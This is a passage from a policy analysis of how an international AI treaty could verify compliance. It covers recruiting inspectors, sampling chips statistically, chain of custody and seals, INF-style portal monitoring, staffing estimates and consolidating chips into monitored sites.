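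Iran's refusals of inspectors in 2023 are the more useful precedent for staffing rules, because they weakened the inspections without breaking the rule on approving inspectors. An AI treaty could let a host refuse a tenth of the nominees each year without giving reasons, and require it to justify any further refusals to the other parties. The limit should apply separately to each specialty. Otherwise, if there were 100 nominees and only ten knew how to find an altered chip, the host could refuse all ten.

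Refusing inspectors because of their nationality would be especially damaging, because many of the best AI chip and training specialists work in the United States or China. If each country refused the other's citizens, an international inspectorate would have to rely on specialists from third countries, and each side might suspect some of them of loyalty to its rival.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

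Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. These rough ranges come from a blog post, not official salary scales, and a fair comparison would also include taxes, pensions and allowances. But by these estimates the engineers earn about 4 to 38 times as much as inspectors, so better benefits would not close the gap.

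The cost is manageable if the inspectorate needs only a few such experts. Twenty of them at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, while the chips in a single 100,000-chip site cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. It may be harder to persuade governments to let an international organization pay some of its inspectors several times as much as its director.

The cheap alternative is to borrow experts from governments or AI companies, which continue to pay them. UNSCOM got its staff this way, but it leaves inspectors dependent on an employer with its own interests. An expert lent by an AI company would also return to a competitor of the firms he had inspected. University researchers may be a better source if they disclose their company funding and the inspectorate keeps them away from sites where they have a stake.

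A ban on later employment makes recruitment even harder. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year but must stay out of the industry for two years after leaving the inspectorate gives up $1 million, or nearly eight years of an inspector's pay at $130,000. The inspectorate could pay former experts part of their lost income during the ban, as some companies do for departing employees they bar from joining a rival.

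The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it already loses a lot of expertise as a result. Even if everyone stayed the full seven years, a seventh of the staff would leave every year. But the same researchers expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an expert hired today would see at least three cycles before reaching the limit. Someone who left the field that long ago may not recognize the newest training methods. A limit of seven years or less therefore seems reasonable for AI experts, while interviewers and technicians could serve longer because their skills last longer.

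### Which tasks need an AI expert

The shortage of experts matters less if non-experts can do most of the work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that operators submit an itemized list of a site's hardware, much as nuclear plants list their material. The list would cover chips, other processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. A trained technician can compare such a list with the racks without knowing how a model learns.

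Monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data center is similar work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides do this jointly, and think it would be feasible in less than two years. Technicians could also install and maintain the inspectorate's cameras.

Judging a model is much harder. A treaty might require developers to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and a cheating developer could submit a weaker model for the test. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which condenses Scher and Thiergart's work, says that techniques for catching such a switch may soon exist in basic form, but that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. An inspectorate could not train technicians to follow a fixed procedure for these tests, because experts have not settled on one.

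The table divides the main tasks on this basis. The division is a judgment, and better instruments could let technicians do some of the experts' work.

| Task | Suitable staff | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hardware with the inventory | Technicians | Server hall |
| Watch gates, install cameras, check seals | Technicians in mixed-nationality pairs | Gates and server hall |
| Compare power, cooling and cables with the plans | Electrical and network engineers | The whole building |
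| Look for alterations inside sample chips | Hardware security specialists | A jointly secured laboratory |
| Interview staff | A trained interviewer and an AI engineer | A meeting room |
| Check job logs and training code | AI experts | A trusted cluster |
| Test what a model can do | AI experts | A trusted cluster |

Most of the people who enter the server hall in this scheme would understand little of what they might overhear about training methods. The experts who would understand it work elsewhere, on records the host has agreed to submit. This makes the experts easier for a host to accept, and lets one expert serve many sites without traveling.

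Technicians may, however, overlook something that is not on their form. For example, they might mistake a new kind of network connection between two halls for routine maintenance, while an AI engineer would ask whether it lets the halls train one model together. An inspectorate could send an expert on a few randomly chosen visits and have experts review the technicians' open questions after the other visits.

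## Counting chips at one site and keeping the count valid

Technicians can check a list of hardware against the racks, but they cannot look at everything in a large data center. Suppose a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per chip to have the server opened, read the identifier and look for signs of tampering. A site with 100,000 chips would take 16,667 hours, or about 139 days for five pairs working around the clock, and the operator would have replaced some of the chips before they finished. Inspectors therefore examine a random sample, as financial auditors do, and draw a conclusion about the rest.

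### How large a sample

Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the inventory is missing or altered. A chip drawn at random is then in order with probability 1 − f. In a large stock, taking out one chip hardly changes the mix, so the probability that n drawn chips are all in order is (1 − f)^n. In every other case the inspectors find at least one bad chip, so the detection probability is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

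To have a probability P of detecting at least one bad chip when a fraction f are bad, inspectors need a random sample of n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f) chips. For a 95 percent chance of detection, they need 299 chips if 1 percent are bad and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are, or roughly 3 / f.

The formula does not include the size of the stock, so 299 chips are enough to detect a 1 percent problem whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, which could be used for a lot of forbidden work. Negotiators should start from the smallest number of chips that would matter. If that number is 5,000, it is 5 percent of a 100,000-chip site, and a sample of 59 is enough. At a million-chip site it is 0.5 percent, and inspectors need to sample 598.

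A clean sample does not prove that a site is clean. If 500 of 100,000 chips are bad, a sample of 299 misses all of them about 22 percent of the time. A sample drawn from the inventory also cannot include chips that the operator left off it. To look for those, inspectors also have to pick random positions in the racks and check that the chips there are in the inventory.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) made an early proposal to sample AI chips at random to catch at least one that had taken part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors would confirm each sampled chip's serial number, read its activity log and check that nobody had tampered with the logging. A chip that took part but logged nothing during the run provides no evidence, so Shavit multiplies f by the chance that a participating chip holds a relevant entry.

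In one of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10^25 operations occupies some 3,800 of an owner's 100,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a trace of its work every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the participating chips will hold evidence by the end. Inspectors then need to check about 63 chips every 30 days, or 771 a year, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. A cheater might use fewer chips for longer, but Shavit calculates that this lowers the detection probability by less than 5 percent, because inspectors would have more chances to draw those chips.

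### When whole racks are affected

Now suppose that the 100,000 chips sit in 1,389 racks of 72, and that the host has altered every chip in 14 racks. That is again about 1 percent of the stock. If inspectors draw racks instead of chips, they need a sample of roughly 267 racks for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 14. (The simple formula gives 296. The correct figure is lower because the inspectors never draw the same rack twice, which matters when they draw a fifth of the total.)

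Examining every chip in 267 racks takes in 19,224 chips, about 64 times the sample of 299. When a host alters whole racks, almost all of that extra work is wasted, because inspectors learn nothing new from the other 71 chips in a rack after examining the first. If the host had scattered 1,000 altered chips over 1,000 different racks, examining three complete racks would be enough. A host that expects inspectors to check complete racks will therefore concentrate its cheating in a few racks.

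Inspectors can avoid most of this work by choosing 267 racks at random and examining one random chip in each. This gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 14 altered racks, and about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of the scattered chips. The table uses the assumed ten minutes per chip and a team of ten inspectors working in pairs.

| Method | Chips examined | Hours for one pair | Hours for five pairs |
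|---|---|---|---|
| Random chips, 1 percent affected | 299 | 50 | 10 |
| Random chips, 0.1 percent affected | 2,995 | 499 | 100 |
| 267 racks, one chip in each | 267 | 45 | 9 |
| 267 racks, every chip | 19,224 | 3,204 | 641 |
| Every chip at the site | 100,000 | 16,667 | 3,333 |

Even the short visits disturb a lot of equipment. A random sample of 299 chips would span about 269 racks, and if the operator must shut down a whole rack to open one server, nearly a fifth of the site goes offline at some point. Ten minutes may also be optimistic. Shavit expects an inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, which in a 1,600-hour working year is up to 1.6 hours per chip, though that includes reading the logs. At 1.6 hours each, 299 chips would take one inspector 478 hours.

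### What the arithmetic assumes

These probabilities hold only if the host doesn't learn which chips will be checked until the inspectors have arrived. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times for this reason. A host that knows the whole sample in advance can make sure those 299 chips pass, which reduces the detection probability to zero. If it knows only half the sample, it can't prepare the other 150 or so chips, and the inspectors have a 78 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 percent of chips.

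The chips also have to stay in place during the count. Otherwise staff could move servers from a hall the inspectors have checked to one they haven't, to replace missing ones. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* contains a similar rule for missiles. Within an hour after the inspectors named a site, the host had to stop removing missiles, launchers and related equipment from it. The inspectors had to arrive within nine hours of naming the site, and could then guard the exits and inspect any vehicle large enough to carry such an item. The inspection could last 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escort agreed. Five pairs of inspectors could sample 299 chips in that time, but not 2,995.

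If the host can copy identifiers, checking a larger sample does not help, because every dummy with the right label passes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a smuggling case in which US prosecutors allege that this happened. They charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send restricted chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of the servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A court has to decide whether the allegations are true, but the method would defeat any inspector who only scans labels.

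Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming some of them by cryptographic attestation. The inspector sends a powered-on chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, which a dummy cannot do. The server should be disconnected from the network during the test, because otherwise a genuine chip elsewhere could supply the answer. Attestation is also hard to do under a rule that inspectors may not connect anything to a port. The host's technician could instead type in the number and show the inspectors the signed answer on a screen.

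Finally, inspectors have to recognize an altered chip when they examine one. If they notice only half of the altered chips they handle, they need to sample 598 chips instead of 299 to detect a 1 percent alteration rate with the same confidence. If the alteration leaves no visible trace, no sample is large enough. Shavit is fairly optimistic that inspectors can spot tampering, because most attacks on a chip's hardware damage it in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially in tamper-evident packaging. An examination that wrongly flags 1 percent of good chips would also produce at least one false alarm in 95 percent of visits to an honest site, if inspectors sample 299 chips per visit.

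### Why a correct count goes out of date

Chips fail, and operators replace them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips replaces 450 a year, or about nine a week. A sample of 299 chips from a year-old inventory would then have a 74 percent chance of including at least one that had since been replaced, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. The study covers one small fleet, so the rate elsewhere could be different. Inspectors will probably see innocent discrepancies whatever the rate, so they need a record that explains them.

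That record is the chain of custody, which shows where each chip has been and who held it. The number of chips at the last count, plus arrivals and minus departures, should match the number in the building now. If a site had 100,000 chips, received 2,400 and sent away 1,900, it should have 100,500, and the record should identify each of them.

The record for a new chip can start at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. A chip may then pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data center, and every transfer produces papers such as shipping documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing these papers would mainly catch unsophisticated smugglers, because documents can be forged and there are many resellers. A treaty would therefore need physical checks at some transfers.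 No central record exists for the millions of chips already in use, so their chain of custody would have to start with the inspectors' first count.

Seals can show that a server has stayed closed since that count. If each of the nine weekly replacements breaks a seal, the site will have about 450 broken seals a year, plus any broken during repairs to fans, memory or cables. Calling inspectors for every one would be impractical. The operator could instead open the server in front of a camera, close it with a numbered seal from a supply the inspectors left behind, and keep the failed chip for their next visit. If the chip weren't kept, a host could report working chips as broken and move them to an undeclared site.

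Cameras can record what happens between visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes them for data centers, storage facilities and transport, to catch tampering directly. The IAEA puts its cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald would also place each camera in view of at least one other, which would record anyone who blocked or opened it. The main new danger is fake video made with AI. As protection, a camera can prove its identity with a key stored in its hardware, and laser scanners can watch the same area, so that a cheater would have to fool several independent systems. Because 100 cameras produce 876,000 hours of video a year, software would have to pick out the moments when something moved, and both sides would have to trust that software.

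Inspectors could also keep sampling chips without visiting the site. Shavit suggested that hosts that do not want inspectors in the building could send selected chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage. Avellar and Grunewald propose a stricter version in which the owner receives a serial number and has 24 to 48 hours to deliver the matching chip to, for example, a nearby US embassy. Six requests a week would cover 312 chips a year, enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1 percent of the stock had disappeared.

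Return requests with a two-day deadline work better for export controls than for a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald want to know whether a chip has left the country, and the deadline tests that well. Under a treaty, the missing chip might be at an undeclared site an hour's drive away, and the host could easily fetch it in time. The requests would still reveal physical tampering, since a damaged chip cannot be repaired in two days without leaving traces.

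### Two sites on the same day

Inspectors can count the chips at each site correctly and still get the national total wrong if the state moves chips between visits. Suppose a state declares two sites with 100,000 chips each but keeps 10,000 of those chips at an undeclared site. If inspectors visit the declared sites a month apart, the state can move 10,000 chips from one to the other before each visit, so both counts come to 100,000. If they visit both sites on the same day, the two counts will total 10,000 fewer than declared.

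Identifiers that nobody can copy would also expose chips borrowed from another site, because a borrowed chip would carry the wrong one. Simultaneous visits are therefore most valuable while identifiers are weak, as they probably will be in a treaty's first years. The INF Treaty allowed each side up to ten inspections at once when checking the other's initial declarations, which it had to finish within 60 days. For data centers, stopping all shipments between declared sites as soon as inspectors name one of them would be cheaper, since every additional team requires more staff.

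### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Portal monitoring means watching everything that passes through a site's gates instead of repeatedly counting what is inside. The best-known precedent is the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet plant in Votkinsk that had assembled SS-20s went on producing the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

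The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their first stages looked alike, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

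On 2 July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect, 24 American inspectors arrived in Votkinsk and 22 Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah. The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so none of its plants posed the same problem. For reciprocity, the treaty let the Soviet side monitor a factory in Magna that had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. For 13 years, each side's inspectors could patrol the fence and watch the gates day and night but could not enter the plant.

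The treaty required the host to send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile through a single portal with at most one road and one rail line. The site could have no more than two other exits, which sensors monitored. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the portal, the host had to declare whether it contained a missile or missile stage at least as big as the banned type. The inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold one. If it was large enough and the host said that it held no missile, they could look inside, and the host had to prove that any big covered object was harmless. If the host declared a missile, the inspectors could measure its canister and image the contents from outside.

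The inspectors were looking for any of the host's intermediate-range missiles, or the longest stage of one, which the treaty counted as a complete missile. The Moscow Times (2015) describes the purpose of the imaging machine, CargoScan, more narrowly but correctly in substance, as making sure that each missile was an intercontinental one and not an SS-20. Eight times per calendar year, the inspectors could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside. They then also had to confirm that no more than one stage resembled a stage of a banned missile. The treaty allowed one such stage, so a first stage that looked like an SS-20's was not a violation. Shorter stages could leave in small vehicles without any check, even though the treaty banned their production too.

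CargoScan was the only part of the verification system that fell behind schedule. The Moscow Times attributes the delay to the machine's technical complexity and long arguments over details, and reports that Senator Jesse Helms used it as evidence that nobody could verify the peace. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides disputed how the machine worked, then agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without weakening it. The Americans then began to scan departing railcars. Each side also watched how the other treated its inspectors. The head of the American team often flew to Magna on his trips home to see how the Soviet inspectors there were faring.

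The right to monitor the gates expired in 2001, and the treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew (NTI's *INF Treaty*). Monitoring the gates gave the United States good evidence about whether banned missiles were leaving this plant, but it could not show what the plant built and kept inside, or what other plants were doing.

### A portal for chips

Gate inspectors at a data center would in one respect have an easier job than those at Votkinsk, because they would only have to record every chip that enters or leaves, without telling forbidden chips from permitted ones. But Votkinsk was manageable because inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, and that rule would not work for chips, which fit in a bag. Arrivals have to be recorded because a site could use unrecorded deliveries to build up an unreported cluster. Inspectors would still need to check an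 occasional sample of chips inside the building to catch any missed at the gate.

Portal monitoring also reveals nothing about how the operator uses the chips, which is a job for devices that record what the chips compute.

Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates in 2024 of how soon such methods could be ready. They rate the feasibility of four of them as high:

- a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, in less than a year
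- joint monitoring of fences and gates, in less than two years
- chip identities that resist forgery, in one to three years
- tamper-evident chips, seals and packaging, in one to five years

They consider basic serial numbers too easy to forge, so they expect some existing chips would need to be modified or replaced. The range for tamper-evident hardware is wide because some versions could be added to existing chips while others require new ones.

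These estimates cover only engineering time, and CargoScan suggests that negotiations can take longer. The registry should be the easiest of the four, yet in 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing that the US government set one up. Two governments that wanted a treaty soon could begin with hand counts, seals, cameras and guarded gates. But a host with good enough dummy chips could pass every count until the governments have identifiers that are hard to forge.

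## Working out how many sites and inspectors are manageable

At ten minutes per chip, three pairs of inspectors could examine a random sample of 299 chips in about 17 hours, which is manageable for one data center. But a treaty would cover hundreds or thousands of data centers, and inspectors would have to return to them repeatedly. Before agreeing to a rule, negotiators therefore need a rough estimate of how many people it would require.

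### A staffing estimate to adjust

The number of field inspectors a treaty needs is

N = S × v × k × d / w

Here S is the number of declared sites, v the visits to each site per year, k the inspectors on each visit, d the working days each inspector spends on a visit, and w the days per year an inspector can spend on visits.

Suppose there are 400 sites, each gets four visits a year, and each visit takes six inspectors ten working days, including travel and reporting. That comes to 96,000 person-days a year. If each inspector can work 200 days a year on inspections, the treaty would require 480 inspectors, or 1.2 per site. For 4,000 sites, it would require 4,800.

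All five inputs are assumptions. Ten days is plausible if the sample takes two and the other eight cover travel, the briefing, comparing the building with its plans, interviews and the report. Two hundred days is probably optimistic, because inspectors also need training and leave. At 150 days the total rises to 640. Teams of four that finished in six days would bring it down to 192.

The host would need another 240 full-time staff to provide one escort per inspector for five days of each visit. It also has to collect the declarations. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain's national authority deals with about 350 organizations a year to gather information on their chemical activities.

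### Putting real sites into the formula

Public data can replace only one of the five inputs, the number of sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses totals from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The large data centers it has identified hold about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. The real share in large data centers is probably higher, because Epoch listed only sites it could confirm from public sources.

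Dividing the 20.2 million chips by the minimum number of chips per site gives the maximum number of sites. For sites with at least 10,000 chips each, the maximum is 2,020. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of how many data centers exceed a given power capacity. They equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The table counts every chip as one H100 and still uses the assumed 1.2 inspectors per site.

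| Smallest site inspected | Ceiling from the chip total | Data centers estimated to exist | Field inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 202 | No estimate | At most 242 |
| 10,000 chips | 2,020 | 335 to 1,325 | 402 to 1,590 |
| 1,000 chips | 20,200 | 1,325 to 30,000 | 1,590 to 36,000 |
| 100 chips | 202,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 | 12,000 to 36,000 |

The estimates in the third column overcount by including data centers with no AI chips, but they also undercount because they are three years old and probably miss many Chinese and company-owned sites. Even so, 400 sites looks reasonable for a treaty that covers only sites with more than about 10,000 chips, and far too few for a stricter one.

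### How soon a visit comes

The staffing formula does not show whether four visits a year are enough. Suppose visits come at random times, at an average rate of r a year, and a violation lasts T years. Inspectors can expect rT visits during the violation. If the visits are independent of each other, the chance that none of them falls in that period is exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

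With four visits a year and a three-month violation, rT is 1 and the chance is 63 percent. Twelve visits a year raise the chance to 95 percent, but 400 sites would then need 1,440 inspectors.

If inspectors visited on fixed dates every quarter, at least one visit would always fall during a three-month violation. But the host would know the dates and could fit a two-month violation between them. Random dates would prevent this planning, but with an average of four visits a year, about 14 percent of the gaps between visits would last more than six months.

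Inspectors who visit during a violation may miss it. If each visit has a probability q of noticing the violation, independently of the others, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−rTq). At q = 0.5, four visits a year give a 39 percent chance of detecting a three-month violation, and twelve give 78 percent. At q = 0.1, twelve visits give 26 percent. For a forbidden training run on declared chips, q may be close to zero unless the inspectors have trustworthy logs, and more visits will then barely improve the chance of detection. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because whatever fooled the first team may fool the next one.

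The model underestimates the chance of detecting violations that leave lasting traces. Inspectors can still discover missing chips or a broken seal months later, so the visit rate mainly determines the delay before detection, which averages 1/r, or three months at four visits a year.

Three months may be too long, because the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Nuclear inspectors have a similar deadline. A report on Iran by the IAEA (2025) gives one month as the agency's goal for detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium. For a 95 percent chance of visiting a data center within a month, inspectors would have to come 36 times a year, which takes about 11 inspectors per site. Keeping two people there around the clock takes about the same number, assuming eight-hour shifts and 200 working days a year, so inspectors might as well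 be stationed there if a treaty needs three visits a month.

### What the IAEA and the OPCW manage

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The numbers were similar in 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at the sites, according to the head of safeguards, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 4.7 days per activity, or the equivalent of two people staying a little over two days. At this rate, the 1,600 annual visits in the staffing example would take up the field time of only 37 inspectors, not counting travel and reports.

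An estimate based on the OPCW is higher. The OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors and planned 200 inspections of chemical sites a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. At two inspections per inspector a year, 1,600 visits would need 800 inspectors. This ratio understates how many inspections each person could do, because OPCW staff have other duties, such as investigating alleged chemical attacks.

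The estimate of 480 falls between the two, and a new AI inspectorate would probably start closer to the OPCW's figure. The IAEA can keep visits short because it has a lot of equipment in place. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. It also does much of its work at headquarters, where, according to Krawec, analysts compare what states report with inspection results and open sources, and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

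Giving every server its own seal would take about 2.5 million seals for 20.2 million chips, at eight chips per server. That is more than 100 times the number of seals the IAEA verified. Inspectors would instead have to seal racks or whole rooms and check a sample.

The available cost figure dates from 2020. The encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* gives the OPCW's budget that year as about €71 million, or €710,000 per inspector if divided by 100 inspectors. That is several times an inspector's pay because the budget also covers laboratories, offices and everything else the organization does. At the same rate, 480 AI inspectors would cost about €340 million a year and 4,800 about €3.4 billion.

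These sums are small for the AI industry but large for an inspectorate. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the safeguards department's growing workload and strained budgets. The department pays for inspections from its regular budget but relies heavily on voluntary contributions to develop better instruments and methods. An AI treaty could avoid some of this financial strain by charging chip owners. A one-time fee of $30 per chip, a thousandth of the $30,000 price assumed earlier, would raise about $600 million from 20.2 million chips.

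### American checks on exported chips

The closest thing to AI chip inspections today is the end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, is responsible for these checks. It can scrutinize even a foreign data center that only houses a customer's servers because, according to Mondaq, the US rules apply to the chips wherever they are.

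Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but so labor-intensive that BIS should reserve it for high-risk exports. They say the bureau is short of money and has outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. That is several times the OPCW's 2020 budget, but it would also fund the bureau's many other duties. Avellar and Grunewald expect a gap to remain even if Congress grants the full amount.

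Its inspectors also lack a good list of the chips that should be at each site. Export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are in the building now. Foreign data centers with a special authorization, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend such record-keeping to others. Even without a list, inspectors can notice large discrepancies, such as a building too small for the chips its owner has bought. After the case in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers, Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to receive the names and credentials of the site's representatives in advance, and to test whether the equipment works.

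Most of the researchers' proposed additions are meant to reduce the need for officials to visit sites. Private auditors accredited by BIS could carry out some inspections. Fixed cameras could show the servers, or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack. If a video walkthrough took two auditors one day each, monthly walkthroughs at 400 sites would need only 48 auditors. The researchers rate both camera methods below an in-person visit because a host could fake the video.

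They rate two other additions as highly effective. One is the short-notice request to hand in a randomly chosen chip. The other is delay-based location verification, which measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place. The response cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is nearby. The researchers cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher server estimate would cover the salaries of only about 96 inspectors at $130,000 each. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in storage, and a skilled adversary could manipulate the delays.

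A treaty could adopt the video and location methods more easily than the accredited auditors, whom a rival government would have little reason to trust. BIS also has leverage that treaty inspectors would lack, because a buyer who turns its officials away risks losing access to American chips. That leverage is weak against a country that makes its own chips.

### Why the number of sites could grow

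The size of the smallest site worth inspecting depends first on the compute threshold. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a treaty has to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same capability. If the required computing halved every year, the threshold would have to fall to a tenth of its original level in a little over three years, and the maximum number of relevant sites would rise tenfold.

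Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops being effective its enforcement breaking point. They compared eight proposals for controlling AI chips, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They say none of the eight includes an analysis of whether its measures would still work as the threshold for regulation falls. Some of these thresholds are already low. One proposal starts regulating at 10^18 operations a second, the combined rated speed of about 1,000 chips at 10^15 each, and another at 10^17, or about 100 chips. A facility of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

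Distributed training has a similar effect even if the threshold stays the same, because when ten sites share a run, each needs only a tenth of the chips. If the threshold also falls tenfold, the smallest relevant site becomes 100 times smaller, which moves an inspectorate from the first row of the table to the third.

Growth in the number of chips matters less. If companies put new chips into larger sites, the inspectorate's workload barely changes, because the sample size needed to detect a given fraction of bad chips stays the same. The workload rises in proportion to the number of chips only if the extra chips go into additional buildings.

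### Inspecting only the largest sites

The simplest way to keep the number of sites manageable is not to inspect small ones. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governing the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because nobody else can afford the largest training runs. Even so, he leaves trial audits and inspections of data centers to the last of five phases in building an international AI agency.

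Whether a treaty can safely exempt small sites depends on how many operations it allows in a single run. At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 operations, 29 days for 10^25 and less than three days for 10^24. Exempting sites below 10,000 chips is therefore defensible if the limit is 10^26 operations, but not if it is 10^24.

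With this remedy, a state can move its cheating into the exempt sites. Ten of them sharing a training run could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training or algorithms improved significantly. An exemption also encourages building just below the limit, so negotiators should at least require owners to declare the exempt sites.

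### Choosing sites at random

Inspectors could instead declare every site eligible and visit a random selection, but this would not add capacity. If 480 inspectors spread their 1,600 visits a year over 4,000 sites, each site gets 0.4 on average, and the chance of a visit during a three-month violation falls from 63 percent to 10 percent.

Random selection works better against violations that involve many sites. If ten of the 4,000 sites take part, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them during the three months is again 63 percent. Spreading a forbidden run over many buildings makes each building less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to visit one. They still have to recognize the violation when they get there, and a small share of a distributed run may look ordinary.

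Sites need not all have the same odds of being inspected. Suppose 200 large sites each get four visits a year by six inspectors for ten days, and the other 3,800 get an average of one random visit a year by two inspectors for four days. The first group takes 240 inspectors and the second 152, so 392 people cover all 4,000 sites. A three-month violation at a small site then has a 22 percent chance of coinciding with a visit. This seems the best use of a limited staff, but it shifts work to the operators, who have to keep records, escorts and procedures ready at all 4,000 sites, even though a small site may not be visited for years.

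### Moving the chips into fewer buildings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would reduce the number of sites by consolidating chips. It is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared that would do so. The draft would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. It would also prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen chips at the assumed speed would need about five years to reach that limit, so the exemption for small clusters is fairly safe as long as they do not work together.

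The world's entire stock of AI chips would fit in about 40 facilities with 500,000 chips each. Keeping two inspectors at every facility around the clock would take about 440 people, and thirty per site, as at Votkinsk, would take 1,200. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips will later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

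Moving the chips would cost far more than it would save on inspectors. At one kilowatt per chip, each of the 40 facilities would need 500 megawatts, and few buildings have that much power. Suppose half the chips have to move and each is idle for a month. If a $30,000 chip lasts four years, the idle time would cost about $6 billion, excluding transport and new buildings. Universities and hospitals with more than two eight-chip servers would have to give up their clusters and rent computing from a monitored site. Armed forces would have to do the same or negotiate an exception, which would weaken the rule.

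Concentrating the chips would also let an operator cut the power to an entire facility from a single point if monitoring failed, which Koopmanschap and Barten count as an advantage. A host government may see the same concentration as a military weakness, because an enemy would need to hit only 40 targets. The drafters acknowledge costs to industry and a risk of leaking sensitive information. Consolidation also covers only the chips that owners hand over or governments find.

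A cheaper version would apply the rule to new chips first. There are few enough chip factories that inspectors could follow each new chip to a monitored site, while older chips would stay where they are until they wear out. If chips last four years, most of the stock would be in monitored facilities after about four years. Until then, the inspectorate would need permanent teams at the new sites and traveling teams for the old ones, so it would need the most staff in the treaty's first years, when trained inspectors are scarcest.

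## Acting on suspicion, refusal and unclear findings

The staffing estimates cover visits to declared sites. A state that wants to cheat may leave its most important building off the list, and routine inspections will never reach it. To check such a building, somebody has to voice a suspicion, name the place and get a team inside quickly. The host may refuse to let the team in, and if it does get in, its findings may still be unclear.

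### How a challenge inspection works

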